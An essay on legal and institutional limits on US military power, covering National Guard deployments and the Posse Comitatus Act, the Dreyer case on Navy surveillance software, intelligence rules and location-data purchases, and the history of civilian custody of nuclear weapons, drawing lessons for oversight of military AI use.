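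That autumn the administration sought to deploy troops in Portland and Chicago. In the Portland case, another Ninth Circuit panel followed the deferential June ruling and sided with Trump, relying partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false. For Chicago, Trump called up 300 Illinois guardsmen on 4 October and brought in guardsmen from Texas the next day. A judge blocked the deployment within the week, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court.

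The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), issued on 23 December, turned on two words in section 12406. The government took "regular forces" to mean civilian officers such as immigration agents. Marty Lederman, a law professor, had argued in a brief that they meant the US military, as Law Dork reports, and six justices provisionally agreed. The majority then reasoned as follows:

1. The president can federalise the Guard under this provision only if he is unable to execute the laws with the regular military.
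2. That probably applies only where the military could legally execute the laws in the first place.
3. The Posse Comitatus Act normally forbids it to.
4. So the president probably has to find an exception to that Act before he can use section 12406 in this way.

The government replied that the president has an inherent power to protect federal staff and buildings. But it also maintained, as administrations have for decades, that guarding a building is not "executing the laws", so soldiers can do it without breaking the Posse Comitatus Act. The majority found it hard to see how the same work could count as executing the laws under section 12406, so protective missions fell outside that section too.

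So a criminal law that prosecutors have almost never used stopped a deployment by limiting what a different law allowed. But the decision was preliminary, and the vote was 6–3. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, objected that Illinois had given up the "regular forces" argument in the lower courts. He also found it surprising that section 12406 did not itself count as an act of Congress authorising the use of troops.

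Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the result on narrower grounds. He imagined a mob about to storm the federal courthouse in Philadelphia when regular troops could not get there in time. Under the majority's reading, the president presumably could not use this provision to call up the Guard to defend the judges. Kavanaugh also noted that the decision left alone the president's claimed power to use regular soldiers for protection, so the president might now send the army where he would once have sent the Guard. This is the ruling's most worrying consequence for anyone who wants fewer professional soldiers on American streets.

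The federalised troops received orders to leave Los Angeles that month, but the case continued. On 23 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 that the original call-up had been unlawful. Two of the three judges who had sided with Trump in June 2025 ruled against him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026), they held that a "rebellion" means a violent, armed, organised and open uprising against the government as a whole, and that the president's claim that he had faced one was outside "a range of honest judgment".

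The administration had tried to drop its appeal before the ruling. *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (RedState, 2026) explains that the majority refused, partly because a party could otherwise avoid an unfavourable precedent and reuse the same arguments later. The third judge dissented because he thought the court should have let the administration drop the appeal. The ruling came sixteen months after the events of June 2025, too late to help the people of Los Angeles then, but Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, considers it important for future emergencies because it confirms that courts can review decisions to federalize the Guard and owe the president only limited deference.

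The National Guard has remained in Washington, D.C. since August 2025, when Trump sent it there to fight crime. Its members have patrolled neighbourhoods and supported arrests. A district judge found the deployment illegal, but in December 2025 an appeals panel suspended that ruling, suggesting that the president may have a "unique power" over the capital's Guard. At a hearing on 14 October 2026, a judge pressed the government on why the mission did not conflict with the Posse Comitatus Act. Nearly 3,000 troops were still there, and the deployment now runs to January 2029, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump's DC National Guard deployment* (2026).

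Just Security notes that elsewhere the president still has two options. He could send regular troops under his claimed inherent power or invoke the Insurrection Act. The reasoning in *Trump v. Illinois* creates obstacles to both but rules out neither. *Presidential Discretion and the Insurrection Act*, a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that losing section 12406 has made the Insurrection Act more tempting, and raises the possibility of troops at polling stations. That is a prediction about one president's intentions, but the commentary is right that the Insurrection Act, the stronger statute, is still available after the states' win on section 12406.

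### Do military patrols reduce crime?

The administration credits the Guard with lowering crime in Washington, but crime there was already falling before the troops arrived. Separating the Guard's effect from the earlier trend would require sending soldiers to some places and not others at random.

Robert Blair and Michael Weintraub studied military policing in Cali, Colombia, and published the results in 2023 as *Little evidence that military policing reduces crime or improves human security*. They compared crime records and resident surveys from city blocks that received intensive military patrols with those from blocks that did not. They found little or no credible evidence that the patrols reduced crime or made people feel safer while they lasted. Crime probably rose after the patrols ended. Residents also reported more abuses in the surveys, although official records showed no such increase.

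Most of the reported abuse came from police officers, not soldiers. This weakens the simplest form of the common argument that soldiers are dangerous on the streets because they train for war. Cali differs from Washington in its crime and its army, so the trial cannot show what the Guard has achieved in Washington. But it does put the burden of proof on officials who assume that soldiers bring order.

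### Twelve forbidden tasks

The best evidence of how the Posse Comitatus Act works in practice is the training that troops received before they went into Los Angeles. Instructors showed them a slide listing twelve law enforcement tasks that the Act prohibits, then told them orally that four of these (security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control) were allowed under a "constitutional exception". *A Test of Limits*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief that quotes Breyer's ruling at length, reports that witnesses told him this instruction had come from the top of the Defense Department. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the instruction in writing on 23 June, after the deployment had begun.

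The Act was partly effective in that eight tasks stayed on the forbidden list, and nobody at the top of the department seems to have argued that soldiers could do any of them. The other four were relabelled, so that breaking up a crowd became protecting federal officers, which soldiers could do. The violations Breyer found, perimeters and traffic blockades, were much closer to the four relabelled tasks than to an arrest or a house search. In Washington the government has relied on a different label, the status of the troops, and so far it has worked.

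Fear of prosecution cannot explain why the eight held. In Feaver's terms, the chance of punishment under the Act is close to zero, so an officer who cared only about punishment would ignore it. The Congressional Research Service attributes compliance mostly to "military self-restraint", and the Los Angeles record supports this. The men planning and commanding that deployment had spent their careers in an institution that taught them policing was not their job. A senior army planner told colleagues on 7 June that federalised guardsmen would lose the power to enforce the law because of the Act. The general in charge testified that his second priority, after his troops' welfare and safety, was making sure they followed the standing rules on the use of force.

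But the same training teaches officers to follow legal guidance from above, and the four exemptions reached the troops as guidance through the chain of command. A sergeant who doubted them could have asked a military lawyer, but that lawyer worked for the department that had issued the exemptions, and Trump had dismissed the services' top lawyers earlier that year.

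## Do the limits on soldiers reach data and software?

Anyone on the street in Los Angeles could see the troops, but a military analyst who sorts phone records with an AI model may work a thousand miles away, without stopping anyone or closing a road. Two sets of rules might still restrain the analyst. The limits on military policing, which grew out of the Posse Comitatus Act, cover help that the armed forces give the police. Separate intelligence rules cover what the armed forces may gather about Americans. The closest precedent under the policing limits involved a Navy investigator's use of search software.

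### A search across Washington State

In 2010 Steve Logan, a civilian agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS), and two colleagues began looking for people who shared child abuse images online. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Michael Dreyer* (2015) describes their method. They used RoundUp, a program designed for a task force of federal, state and local police. RoundUp searches networks where people share files directly from their own computers, looking for files that match a database of known illegal ones. It compares the files' hash values, which are strings of characters calculated from each file's contents and used to identify it.

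In 2011, Logan, who was stationed in Georgia, searched one of these networks across all of Washington State at the request of NCIS agents there. RoundUp could narrow a search by place but could not pick out service members. The search found an internet address that had shared several of the files, and Logan downloaded two images and a video from it. He then asked for a subpoena to find out whose address it was because, he said, so many military people lived in the area that the suspect was likely to be one of them.

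The internet provider identified the subscriber as Michael Dreyer, a civilian. Logan sent his report to an NCIS agent in Washington, who passed it to the local police. They used it to get a warrant for Dreyer's home. A later federal search of his computer found 21 videos and more than 1,300 images. A jury convicted him, and he received an eighteen-year sentence.

Dreyer argued that the Navy had been doing police work. The Posse Comitatus Act did not yet name the Navy, but a 1981 statute requires the defence secretary to issue regulations barring service members from taking a direct part in searches, arrests and similar activities. In *United States v. Dreyer* (2014), all three judges on the Ninth Circuit panel agreed that Logan had broken these limits, and two voted to exclude the evidence. The court accused the Navy of "a profound lack of regard" for the limits on its role in civilian society,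 as quoted in EPIC's *Appeals Court Limits Military Surveillance of Civilian Internet Use* (2014).

Eleven judges reheard the case in 2015. Eight of them again found a violation and rejected the government's three main arguments:

- The government said NCIS was a civilian agency. The judges replied that the limits restrain the military's "strength and authority", which a civilian working for the Navy also uses.
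- It said Logan had merely passed on information. But he had started the investigation, and the police warrant rested on his report. Logan himself had testified that he was not doing "surveillance", which meant watching, but an "investigation", which was active. Pentagon policy prohibited both.
- It said he was looking for sailors. The Navy may investigate its own people, but Logan's search covered every computer sharing files on that network in the state, and he called this his standard practice.

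Judge Barry Silverman, joined by one colleague, saw nothing wrong with what Logan did. He compared Logan to the Shore Patrol, which goes into bars to look for misbehaving sailors and can call the police if it sees a civilian commit a crime. Anyone with the right software, he wrote, could have done the same as Logan. The comparison fairly describes how Logan came across Dreyer, but a patrol entering a bar near a port has much better reason to expect sailors there than Logan had to expect military personnel when he searched a whole state.

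All eleven judges nevertheless let the evidence in. The majority blamed confusion inside the Navy, not deliberate defiance, and wanted to give it a chance to correct itself. They accepted the government's word that it was changing its practices, although Logan had testified that NCIS put no restrictions on him even after the 2014 ruling. Judge Marsha Berzon, who had written that ruling, changed her mind about excluding the evidence but said courts should exclude such evidence if the same thing happened again. Three judges thought courts should never do so, because Congress had authorised exclusion for unlawful wiretaps and foreign-intelligence surveillance but not for breaches of these limits.

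### From RoundUp to a frontier model

*Dreyer* settles that someone can break the policing limits from a desk, at least in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. It also shows that using openly available data is not a defence. Under the court's earlier decisions, people have no Fourth Amendment privacy in files they share with the public. An ordinary detective could therefore have run Logan's search without a warrant, but the search was unlawful because Logan worked for the Navy.

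The breadth of a search also matters. The judges thought a RoundUp search around a remote base might be acceptable if it took in very few civilians. An AI system could check every result against military personnel records and show the analyst only the service members. That would fix RoundUp's main defect, but the software would still have to examine everyone to find the service members. *Dreyer* does not address whether a military purpose has to limit what the software examines or only what the analyst sees.

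It is also unclear whether a military analyst who runs a single query for an investigation that the police started has become an investigator or has only supplied technical support. A court would have to decide. The limits also may not cover contractors who operate an AI system for the Pentagon, because the regulations it issued in 2013 define its personnel as officers, enlisted members and civilian employees, and do not list contractors.

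The Pentagon had withdrawn the previous regulations in 1993 and issued no replacement for twenty years, although the statute required one. The court had to rely on the statute and on internal policies that had stayed in force.

The largest gap in these limits concerns purpose. Logan was investigating a crime, but an analyst who identifies people at a protest to warn nearby troops of danger can say he is gathering intelligence, not evidence.

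### Intelligence on Americans

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, is the main presidential order on what intelligence agencies may do. They may collect, keep and share information about "US persons" (mainly citizens and permanent residents) only under procedures the attorney general has approved. The order lists the kinds of information they may gather, such as foreign intelligence and publicly available information.

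For the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, most of these procedures are in Manual 5240.01. A separate annex, the Department of Defense's *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DoD Intelligence Activities* (2021), covers communications intercepts. The department marked the annex as not cleared for public release.

The manual's protections depend on when an agency has "collected" information. Until 2016, that was when the agency officially accepted the information for use, so it could have held a large file on Americans on a computer without having "collected" it under the rules. The current manual counts information as collected "upon receipt". According to a Department of Defense fact sheet (2016), this change makes all the protections apply from that point, including the limits on how long an agency may keep the information.

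This definition is stricter about storing data, but under it, running an AI model over a file the agency already holds is not a new collection. Suppose an agency received phone records last year while pursuing a foreign spy. If an analyst now uses a model to search them for people who attended a protest, the collection is already over, so the manual's rules on searching apply. A search must be relevant to an authorised purpose, and analysts must tailor it, as far as practicable, to avoid returning irrelevant information about Americans.

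Those rules are easy to apply when an analyst searches for a name, but harder when the analyst asks for "unusual patterns", because nobody knows in advance whose records will come back. The model may also infer something that was in no record, such as a person's religion from her phone's location on Friday afternoons. The agency never received that fact from anyone, so a definition based on receipt does not clearly cover it. The safest reading, though not explicit in the definition, is that an inference about an American should get the same protection as the data behind it.

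The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 covers wiretaps and similar surveillance inside the United States for intelligence purposes, and generally requires an order from a special court. Congress added Section 702 in 2008 so that agencies could obtain foreigners' messages from American companies without an individual order for each target. The messages collected also include those from Americans who write to these foreigners. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after several short extensions, according to Criminal Legal News. The Act generally does not apply when an agency buys records from a willing seller, because the agency is not intercepting communications or compelling anyone to hand over records.

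### Buying what a warrant would require

Phone apps and advertising networks gather people's locations, and data brokers sell the data. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main agency for intelligence on foreign militaries, told Senator Ron Wyden in a memo that it was paying another agency to buy such data. Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data* (2021) reports that the data arrived unsorted by country. The DIA moved the U.S. locations to a separate database. Five times in two and a half years, it had given its analysts permission to search that database.

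DIA staff needed approval from the agency's general counsel, oversight office and senior leadership before each search, according to Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans’ phone location data*. This is a real check, but we can't work out from five approvals how many people the agency examined, since a single search could cover one phone or every phone in a city. A model that can sort the results makes a citywide search much more useful.

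The DIA argued that *Carpenter v. United States* did not apply to data that anyone could buy. In that 2018 case, the Supreme Court decided that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. A January 2022 report for the Director of National Intelligence described the DIA's position without endorsing it, and warned that location data could identify every person at a protest.

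In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court extended the protection to location records that police obtained from Google. They had used a geofence warrant, which police use to ask a company which phones were in a given area at a given time. The justices left it to the lower court to decide whether this particular warrant was reasonable (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026, *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*).

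*Chatrie* weakens the argument that people lose their privacy by letting a company hold their data. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote that police intrude on that privacy "when they demand the information", according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), and police can buy data from a broker without demanding it. The NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, says only that the ruling could limit purchases from brokers and surveillance of file-sharing networks, the kind that caught Dreyer. Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, warns that without legislation the decision may be a high-water mark for digital privacy.

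Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, defended the purchases at a hearing in March 2026. He argued that if anyone else can buy the data, the FBI should be able to buy it to find a child molester or a cartel leader. He compared this to the rule that police may search rubbish left at the kerb. It would be odd if an advertiser could follow a suspect's phone and a detective could not. But police can arrest people, which advertisers cannot, and a broker's file can show where people across a whole city sleep, whereas a search of rubbish at the kerb covers one house.

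Cotton's argument is even weaker when applied to the military. In *Dreyer*, Logan used data that anyone could get, and he still broke the limits. A court that followed *Dreyer* could allow the FBI to buy a file and still forbid a military agency to search it for criminals. The DIA can answer that it searches for intelligence, not criminals. At the same hearing, Wyden asked the DIA's director, Lieutenant General James Adams, whether the agency was still buying Americans' location data. Adams said its purchases were lawful but did not answer yes or no.

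### Equipment without soldiers

The military can also strengthen the police without sending troops. Under the 1033 programme, named after a section of a 1996 defence law, the Pentagon gives surplus equipment to police forces. After the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, President Obama barred transfers of some items, such as grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles. According to LSU's *New Study Findings* (2020), President Trump lifted the ban in 2017, citing research that found the equipment reduced crime.

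Anna Gunderson of Louisiana State University and colleagues at Emory University checked the records behind the two economics papers that the Justice Department had relied on. They found serious flaws in the data, which came from a 2014 records request. More detailed audit data gave no evidence that the equipment had reduced crime.

In *Police demilitarization and violent crime*, Lowande (2020) reached a similar conclusion from 3.8 million archived inventory records. He found that most of the variation in police militarisation came from sources that earlier studies had not observed. He also studied Obama's recall of equipment and found little evidence that it affected violent crime or officers' safety. The same data problems undermine studies that found military equipment makes police more violent. *Nature Human Behaviour* published both reanalyses online in December 2020 and in its February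 2021 issue.

Armoured vehicles are large, have serial numbers and belong in an inventory, yet for years researchers misjudged the effects of giving them to police because the records were poor. Access to a model can be harder to trace, since it may leave only an account name and a log. It is also harder to reverse. Obama could order police to return vehicles, and a president can cancel an account, but a detective would still know the names he had already seen, and a copy of a model's weights is hard to get back.

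The rules treat software, data and people differently. The military may lend the police equipment and give them information it collects during normal operations, but the 2013 regulations forbid Pentagon employees to collect evidence or carry out surveillance for the police. Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies provide specialised equipment, technical knowledge and expert staff to other federal departments, and to local police when lives are in danger. The agency's general counsel must approve each loan of expert staff.

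A military engineer may be able to install a model for a police department and train detectives to use it. If he stays and runs the searches himself, he looks much more like Logan. The police get the same answer either way, and if the model is good enough, they have little need for him to stay.

### The phone records, three ways

In the earlier example, where an officer wanted to trace phones from the clashes, the rules depend on where the records came from and who runs the model.

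Suppose a military intelligence agency bought the records from a broker. In the DIA's view, it did not need a warrant. The records counted as collected when the agency received them. If the agency follows the DIA's practice, the officer needs high-level approval to search the American part, as well as an intelligence purpose. Unrest in an American city is not enough by itself, although suspected foreign involvement might be. If the officer's command is not an intelligence unit, a 1980 Pentagon directive generally bars it from gathering information on civilians who have no connection with the department. The defence secretary can, however, authorise such gathering when a civil disturbance threatens to overwhelm the local authorities.

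If the officer set out to find offenders and then gives the model's list to the police, *Dreyer* suggests that he has broken the policing limits, because the military started the investigation that the police finished. If he keeps the list inside the command, those limits probably do not apply.

The people on the list wouldn't know about the search, although the agency's lawyers, oversight office and leaders would, and a senator who asked the right question might find out later. If prosecutors charged someone on the list and the government disclosed where the tip came from, that person could ask a judge to exclude the evidence. After *Dreyer*, the judge would probably refuse unless the military had done this repeatedly. People who weren't charged would struggle to get into court. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a suit over the army's surveillance of civilian political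 activity because the plaintiffs said only that it discouraged them from speaking and could not point to a more specific injury.

A defendant is better off if the police obtained the records from a company like Google and passed them to the command. After *Chatrie*, obtaining the records is a search, so the police would normally go to a judge first. The judge might approve a request for records of phones near the clashes but object to using them to work out where every owner sleeps. He can object only if the application mentions that use, and a detective might not think to describe what a model will do with the records afterwards.

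Whether the military's part is lawful then depends on who runs the search. If a military analyst runs it and writes the report, the police are using the analyst as an investigator, which the limits forbid. If detectives question a model on a military server themselves, the arrangement looks more like borrowing equipment. Defence lawyers can usually get the warrant papers, and a judge can exclude the evidence if the warrant was invalid or the police went beyond it. But if the warrant was sound and only the military's help was unlawful, the defendant is in the same position as the defendant in *Dreyer*.

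In the last version, the military lends its model to a civilian agency, such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which has bought its own records. No soldier or Pentagon employee sees the data, so the limits on military policing do not apply. The manual on military intelligence does not cover ICE's staff either. The Fourth Amendment does apply to ICE, but according to the ACLU, the agency has argued in a legal memo that purchased location data differs from the records in *Carpenter*. The memo predates *Chatrie*, and a court might now reject its argument.

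The Pentagon would know what ICE had asked the model only if the model ran on Pentagon servers and someone there read the logs. If the Pentagon had given ICE a copy of the weights, it would have no logs. A defendant could challenge the purchase under *Chatrie*, but he could not complain of military policing, because formally there was none. A protester whom ICE never charged would probably not learn that the list existed.

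## What did civilian control of nuclear weapons achieve?

The rules on policing and intelligence limit what soldiers may do with tools they already have. After the Second World War, the United States took a stricter approach to the atomic bomb and gave a civilian agency custody of the weapons. The agency had lost custody of part of the stockpile by 1951 and gave up the last of it in 1967. Presidents kept most of the power to decide whether the weapons were used, but by other means.

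### Two bills

In the autumn of 1945 the army still ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that had built the bomb, and it helped to draft a bill on atomic energy in peacetime. Under the May-Johnson bill, serving officers could have sat on a part-time governing board and held the two full-time jobs beneath it. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against the bill. According to *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012), opponents feared that military control would bring an unthinking arms race, bypass democracy and make life unpleasant for scientists. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, thinks it was not entirely fair to call May-Johnson a military bill.

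Senator Brien McMahon wrote a rival bill with the scientists' help. At first it gave the military no say over the new agency, but General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, persuaded another senator to add a military committee, according to the Nuclear Museum. President Truman signed the McMahon bill on 1 August 1946, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The scientists had wanted openness, but the law allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States.

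In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress set up:

- **The Atomic Energy Commission**, five full-time civilians whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. It owned the bombs, all the uranium and plutonium that could fuel them, and every plant that could make enough for a weapon.
- **The Military Liaison Committee**, which the commission had to consult on military matters. If the committee objected to a decision, the war or navy secretary could take the dispute to the president.
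- **The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy**, nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in each chamber. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed".

The Act also let the president direct the commission "from time to time" to deliver weapons to the armed forces, but it did not settle who could order an attack. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry in the online archive The President and the Bomb, stresses this difference between custody (who physically has the weapons) and use.

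### Truman's refusal

The commission had few weapons in its custody at first. In April 1947 it told Truman that the country had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no team competent to assemble one. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), an account of the dispute by the Pentagon's Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), records that he was shocked.

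The military still wanted the bombs. General Kenneth Nichols argued in a 1948 memorandum that the chain of command should "run straight and clean" from the president to the unit that fights, because a task under two authorities can fail through simple confusion. He also argued that crews could not rely on a weapon unless they had handled and repaired it themselves. Norris Bradbury, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, and that skilled civilians who inspected them would also find ways to improve them. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, had a further reason to keep the bombs in civilian hands. Wellerstein reads his journals as showing that he thought the military was far too eager to use them.

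In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to England and West Germany, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. On 21 July Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to hand the stockpile to the armed forces. Truman refused, and three days later he said publicly that custody of atomic weapons belonged to "the civil authorities". Forrestal said the president had told him privately that he might reconsider after the autumn elections, so principle was probably not Truman's only reason for refusing.

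Civilian custody was already limited in practice. By 1950 the commission had eleven people at one storage site, code-named Baker, and the military had about 500. Soldiers guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons there under the commission's supervision.

### From 13 bombs to 30,000

Early atomic bombs had a removable core of uranium or plutonium, which was transported separately. Without it, the casing, explosives and electronics could not cause a nuclear explosion. In 1950, around the start of the Korean War, Truman used this separation to send the other parts overseas while leaving the cores with the commission.

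| Year | Weapons in the stockpile | In military custody | What the president decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 56 | None | Truman refuses to transfer them |
| 1951 | 438 | A small number | Truman sends the first cores to Guam |
| 1953 | 1,161 | A few dozen at the start of the year | Eisenhower releases cores to match bomb parts already deployed |
| 1955 | 2,280 | Nearly half, under the plans of the time | Eisenhower approves wide dispersal but leaves the largest weapons with the commission |
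| 1959 | 12,305 | About 82% | Eisenhower hands over every weapon at a military base or at sea |
| 1967 | About 30,000 | All finished weapons | Johnson hands over the rest |

In April 1951 Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, somehow learned that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had asked for complete weapons. Truman had already agreed to the request by the time he called Dean in. Dean saw this as the end of civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve. At least one member of the commission already considered its custody of the weapons "an empty concept".

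In 1955 President Eisenhower tried to keep weapons above 600 kilotons, roughly forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, in civilian custody even at military bases. The commission sent its own custodians to bomber bases and ships, where they relied largely on military networks to contact headquarters. Officers complained that the arrangement was slow. If a crew had to evacuate a threatened base before the transfer order came, it would take off without the bomb's core and have to land again before it could attack. A civilian on a ship might also reveal what it carried.

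The commission responded by appointing the base commanders and ships' captains as its custodians, so the officers who would use the weapons were also responsible for keeping them from the military on the civilians' behalf.

By 1966 the commission held only 1,800 weapons, about 6% of the U.S. stockpile, at eight military sites. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving up custody of them, which would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson agreed in February 1967.

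### Why did custody erode?

Most of the pressure on civilian control came from the need for speed. In 1948 planners could assume they had hours or days to decide, but by the 1960s missiles stood ready in silos and submarines, and that time had fallen to minutes. The military's wish to disperse the weapons added to the pressure. Commanders planned to use most of them in the first few days of a war, so they wanted them next to the aircraft, and a stockpile spread across many places was harder for an enemy to destroy. The Berlin blockade and the Korean War made these arguments more urgent.

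Wellerstein adds that later commissioners fought less hard than Lilienthal, and that newer bombs had the core sealed inside, so nobody could store it separately. But he warns against blaming the engineering, because designers could have kept the cores separate if civilian custody had been the priority.

Civilian custody of nuclear weapons ended in small steps, some barely noticed, and no president ever announced that it had failed. In December 1954 Eisenhower wrote that he would direct the transfer of weapons "in separate actions from time to time". His defence secretary then wrote to the Joint Chiefs that only additional transfers would need his approval. The Pentagon's history notes the difference between the two letters and reports no sign that anyone argued about it.

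That history was written by the side that won the dispute, and it describes the ending as harmonious. The commission, which lost, gave much the same account in a 1961 paper that reached the White House with *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*. The commission titled one part "Breakdown of AEC Custody" and admitted that it had made no concerted effort to defend civilian control after the spring of 1956. Sam Belk, the aide who forwarded the paper, thought the commission still wanted custody and had argued for it badly.

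Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) distinguishes "assertive" control, where civilians physically restrict what the military can do with nuclear weapons, from "delegative" control, where they trust officers to follow orders. Custody of the weapons began as assertive control and drifted towards delegative control. In the 1960s presidents moved it part of the way back.

### Coded locks

By then Eisenhower had also delegated some of his authority to use nuclear weapons. In 1956 he approved in advance their use to defend the United States against air attack, and from 1957 he let field commanders use them in some other situations without asking him first.

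Allied air forces were a separate worry. By 1960 some NATO countries kept aircraft on fifteen-minute alert with American bombs attached. American custodians stood by under a rule that nobody should be able to get a weapon without authorisation except by force. Chet Holifield, the acting chairman of the Joint Committee, accepted that a guard might control a bomb while the plane was on the ground, but not after it took off.

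Holifield led a group from the committee to Europe to investigate. They reported in early 1961 that the Pentagon had let allied forces go on alert with complete weapons without telling Congress, and they doubted this was legal. They recommended putting a **permissive action link** on every weapon in NATO Europe.

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. It blocks the arming system until someone enters the right code, so a soldier or an ally who seizes the weapon cannot simply set it off. President Kennedy ordered these locks for nuclear weapons in NATO Europe in June 1962. The presidential plan for the 1965 fiscal year still called for fitting them "at the earliest practicable date" to weapons held by both American and allied units, with priority for weapons on alert.

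Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Feaver called the conflict between these requirements the always/never dilemma, and locks make it easier to see. A lock that requires a code helps prevent unauthorized use, but it can also block an authorized attack. If the first enemy missile destroys the headquarters that holds the codes, a bomber crew with a lawful order may be unable to arm its weapon. Removing the lock solves that problem but leaves the crew able to attack without an order.

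How far officers went to protect "always" is disputed. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said in 2004 that the Air Force had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, which would have made the locks useless. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code to enable a missile. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If Blair was right, the Air Force chose the code for a lock that civilians had ordered to restrain it. His claim concerns the missiles' launch system, not the locks on bombs in Europe. The Navy's submarine missiles had no comparable lock during the Cold War, and the Navy relied on procedures that required several crew members to act together.

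Like locks, people could also prevent the soldiers operating a weapon from arming it on their own. In January 1969, National Guard soldiers still ran more than half of the active air defence units in the continental United States, but they could not have custody of the nuclear warheads because they were not Pentagon employees. At each site, a separate federal team controlled the plug that armed the warhead.

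### What is left

The Energy Department inherited the commission's weapons work and still designs, builds and dismantles warheads, using contractors to operate its laboratories and plants. It also runs some of the government's largest AI computers. The military holds the finished weapons, but only the president can order their use, and he does not need the agreement of Congress or the defence secretary. Some members of Congress have proposed banning AI from making that decision, but the ban would not give anyone a veto over the president's order.

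This arrangement protects fairly well against a general who wants to start a nuclear war, but very little against a president who does. Civilian custody would not have helped much against such a president either, since the 1946 Act let the president order the commission to hand over the weapons.

Civilian custody did not keep the arsenal small. In 1949 Lilienthal complained that nobody had shown him evidence for the large increase the military wanted, but he lost the argument. Wellerstein still thinks Lilienthal and Truman were right to treat the bomb as special in the early years, and suspects that a more casual attitude could have led to disaster in Europe or Asia. We can't know how the Berlin crisis would have gone if the military had held the bombs, but Wellerstein's guess is reasonable, because the habit of first asking the president developed while the military could not get the weapons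 without him.

Civilians also regained some control after losing custody of the weapons. In the mid-1960s a presidential directive set the first fixed ceilings on nuclear weapons in Europe. The Joint Chiefs called these ceilings "arbitrary and illogical" and asked for more weapons, but the Pentagon's civilian leaders kept the ceilings. They could do this without custody as long as they knew how many weapons there were and where.

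### Would it work for AI?

The most obvious difference from frontier AI is that the government already owned the bombs and the factories in 1946. Congress banned private ownership of any plant that could produce a bomb's worth of material, cancelled patents on inventions useful only for weapons, and promised compensation. To do the same with frontier AI, the government would have to take over companies whose main customers are not the military. It would be easier to copy a less drastic part of the Act, which let private contractors run the commission's plants if they accepted frequent inspections by its staff. The government could make such inspections a condition of a contract with an AI company, although they would check the company and not the soldiers using its model.

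Copying weights undermines custody more directly. When the commission sent a bomb to Guam, it had one fewer at home, and Eisenhower personally signed for each batch he released. A developer that delivers a model's weights still has them, and so may anyone else who had access to the disk. An agency could recall a bomb and check its serial number, but it could never be sure it had recalled every copy of a model. The commission could also give researchers fissile material in amounts too small for a weapon. A model can't be divided into safe amounts like this, and although a developer can offer a weaker model, judging what it can do is harder than weighing uranium.

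Nuclear weapons are also almost never used, so a president can reserve each decision to use them for himself. The Pentagon, by contrast, has many AI users, who presumably want help with a document most of the time. Civilian custodians proved too slow even for weapons that nobody was firing, so having a civilian approve every prompt would be impractical. Civilian approval would be practical only for a few kinds of use, such as searching Americans' location records, and somebody would have to notice when an ordinary task turned into one of them.

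The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for computing power. Large data centres, like uranium enrichment plants, are expensive, hard to hide and possible to count. A ceiling on the computing power available to a command could work much as the warhead ceilings in Europe did. However, by counting warheads, McNamara's staff could learn most of what they needed to know about what the weapons could do. Counting chips shows how much work a command can do with AI, but not what that work is, because the same chips can plan fuel deliveries or sort data from protesters' phones. Limits on training infrastructure also don't restrict models that already exist.

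A coded lock for AI is possible in principle. The military could keep the weights encrypted and release the key only to approved users on approved machines, which would help if someone stole the disks. But an AI lock would have to distinguish lawful from unlawful requests by the same authorised officer, whereas a permissive action link, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, only has to distinguish authorised orders from unauthorised ones.

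The clearest lesson for AI is to be wary of overseers who depend on the people they oversee. The commission was the legal custodian at site Baker, but it had eleven staff among 500 soldiers, and its later custodians reported over military networks. An inspector who can see an AI system's logs only when the command sends them is in a similar position. The Joint Committee did better because it had a legal right to information, had its own staff, and was willing to go to Europe and look for itself. Even so, it discovered the alert arrangements only after they had begun. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, finds that legislatures often lack both access and capacity when governments use AI in these areas.

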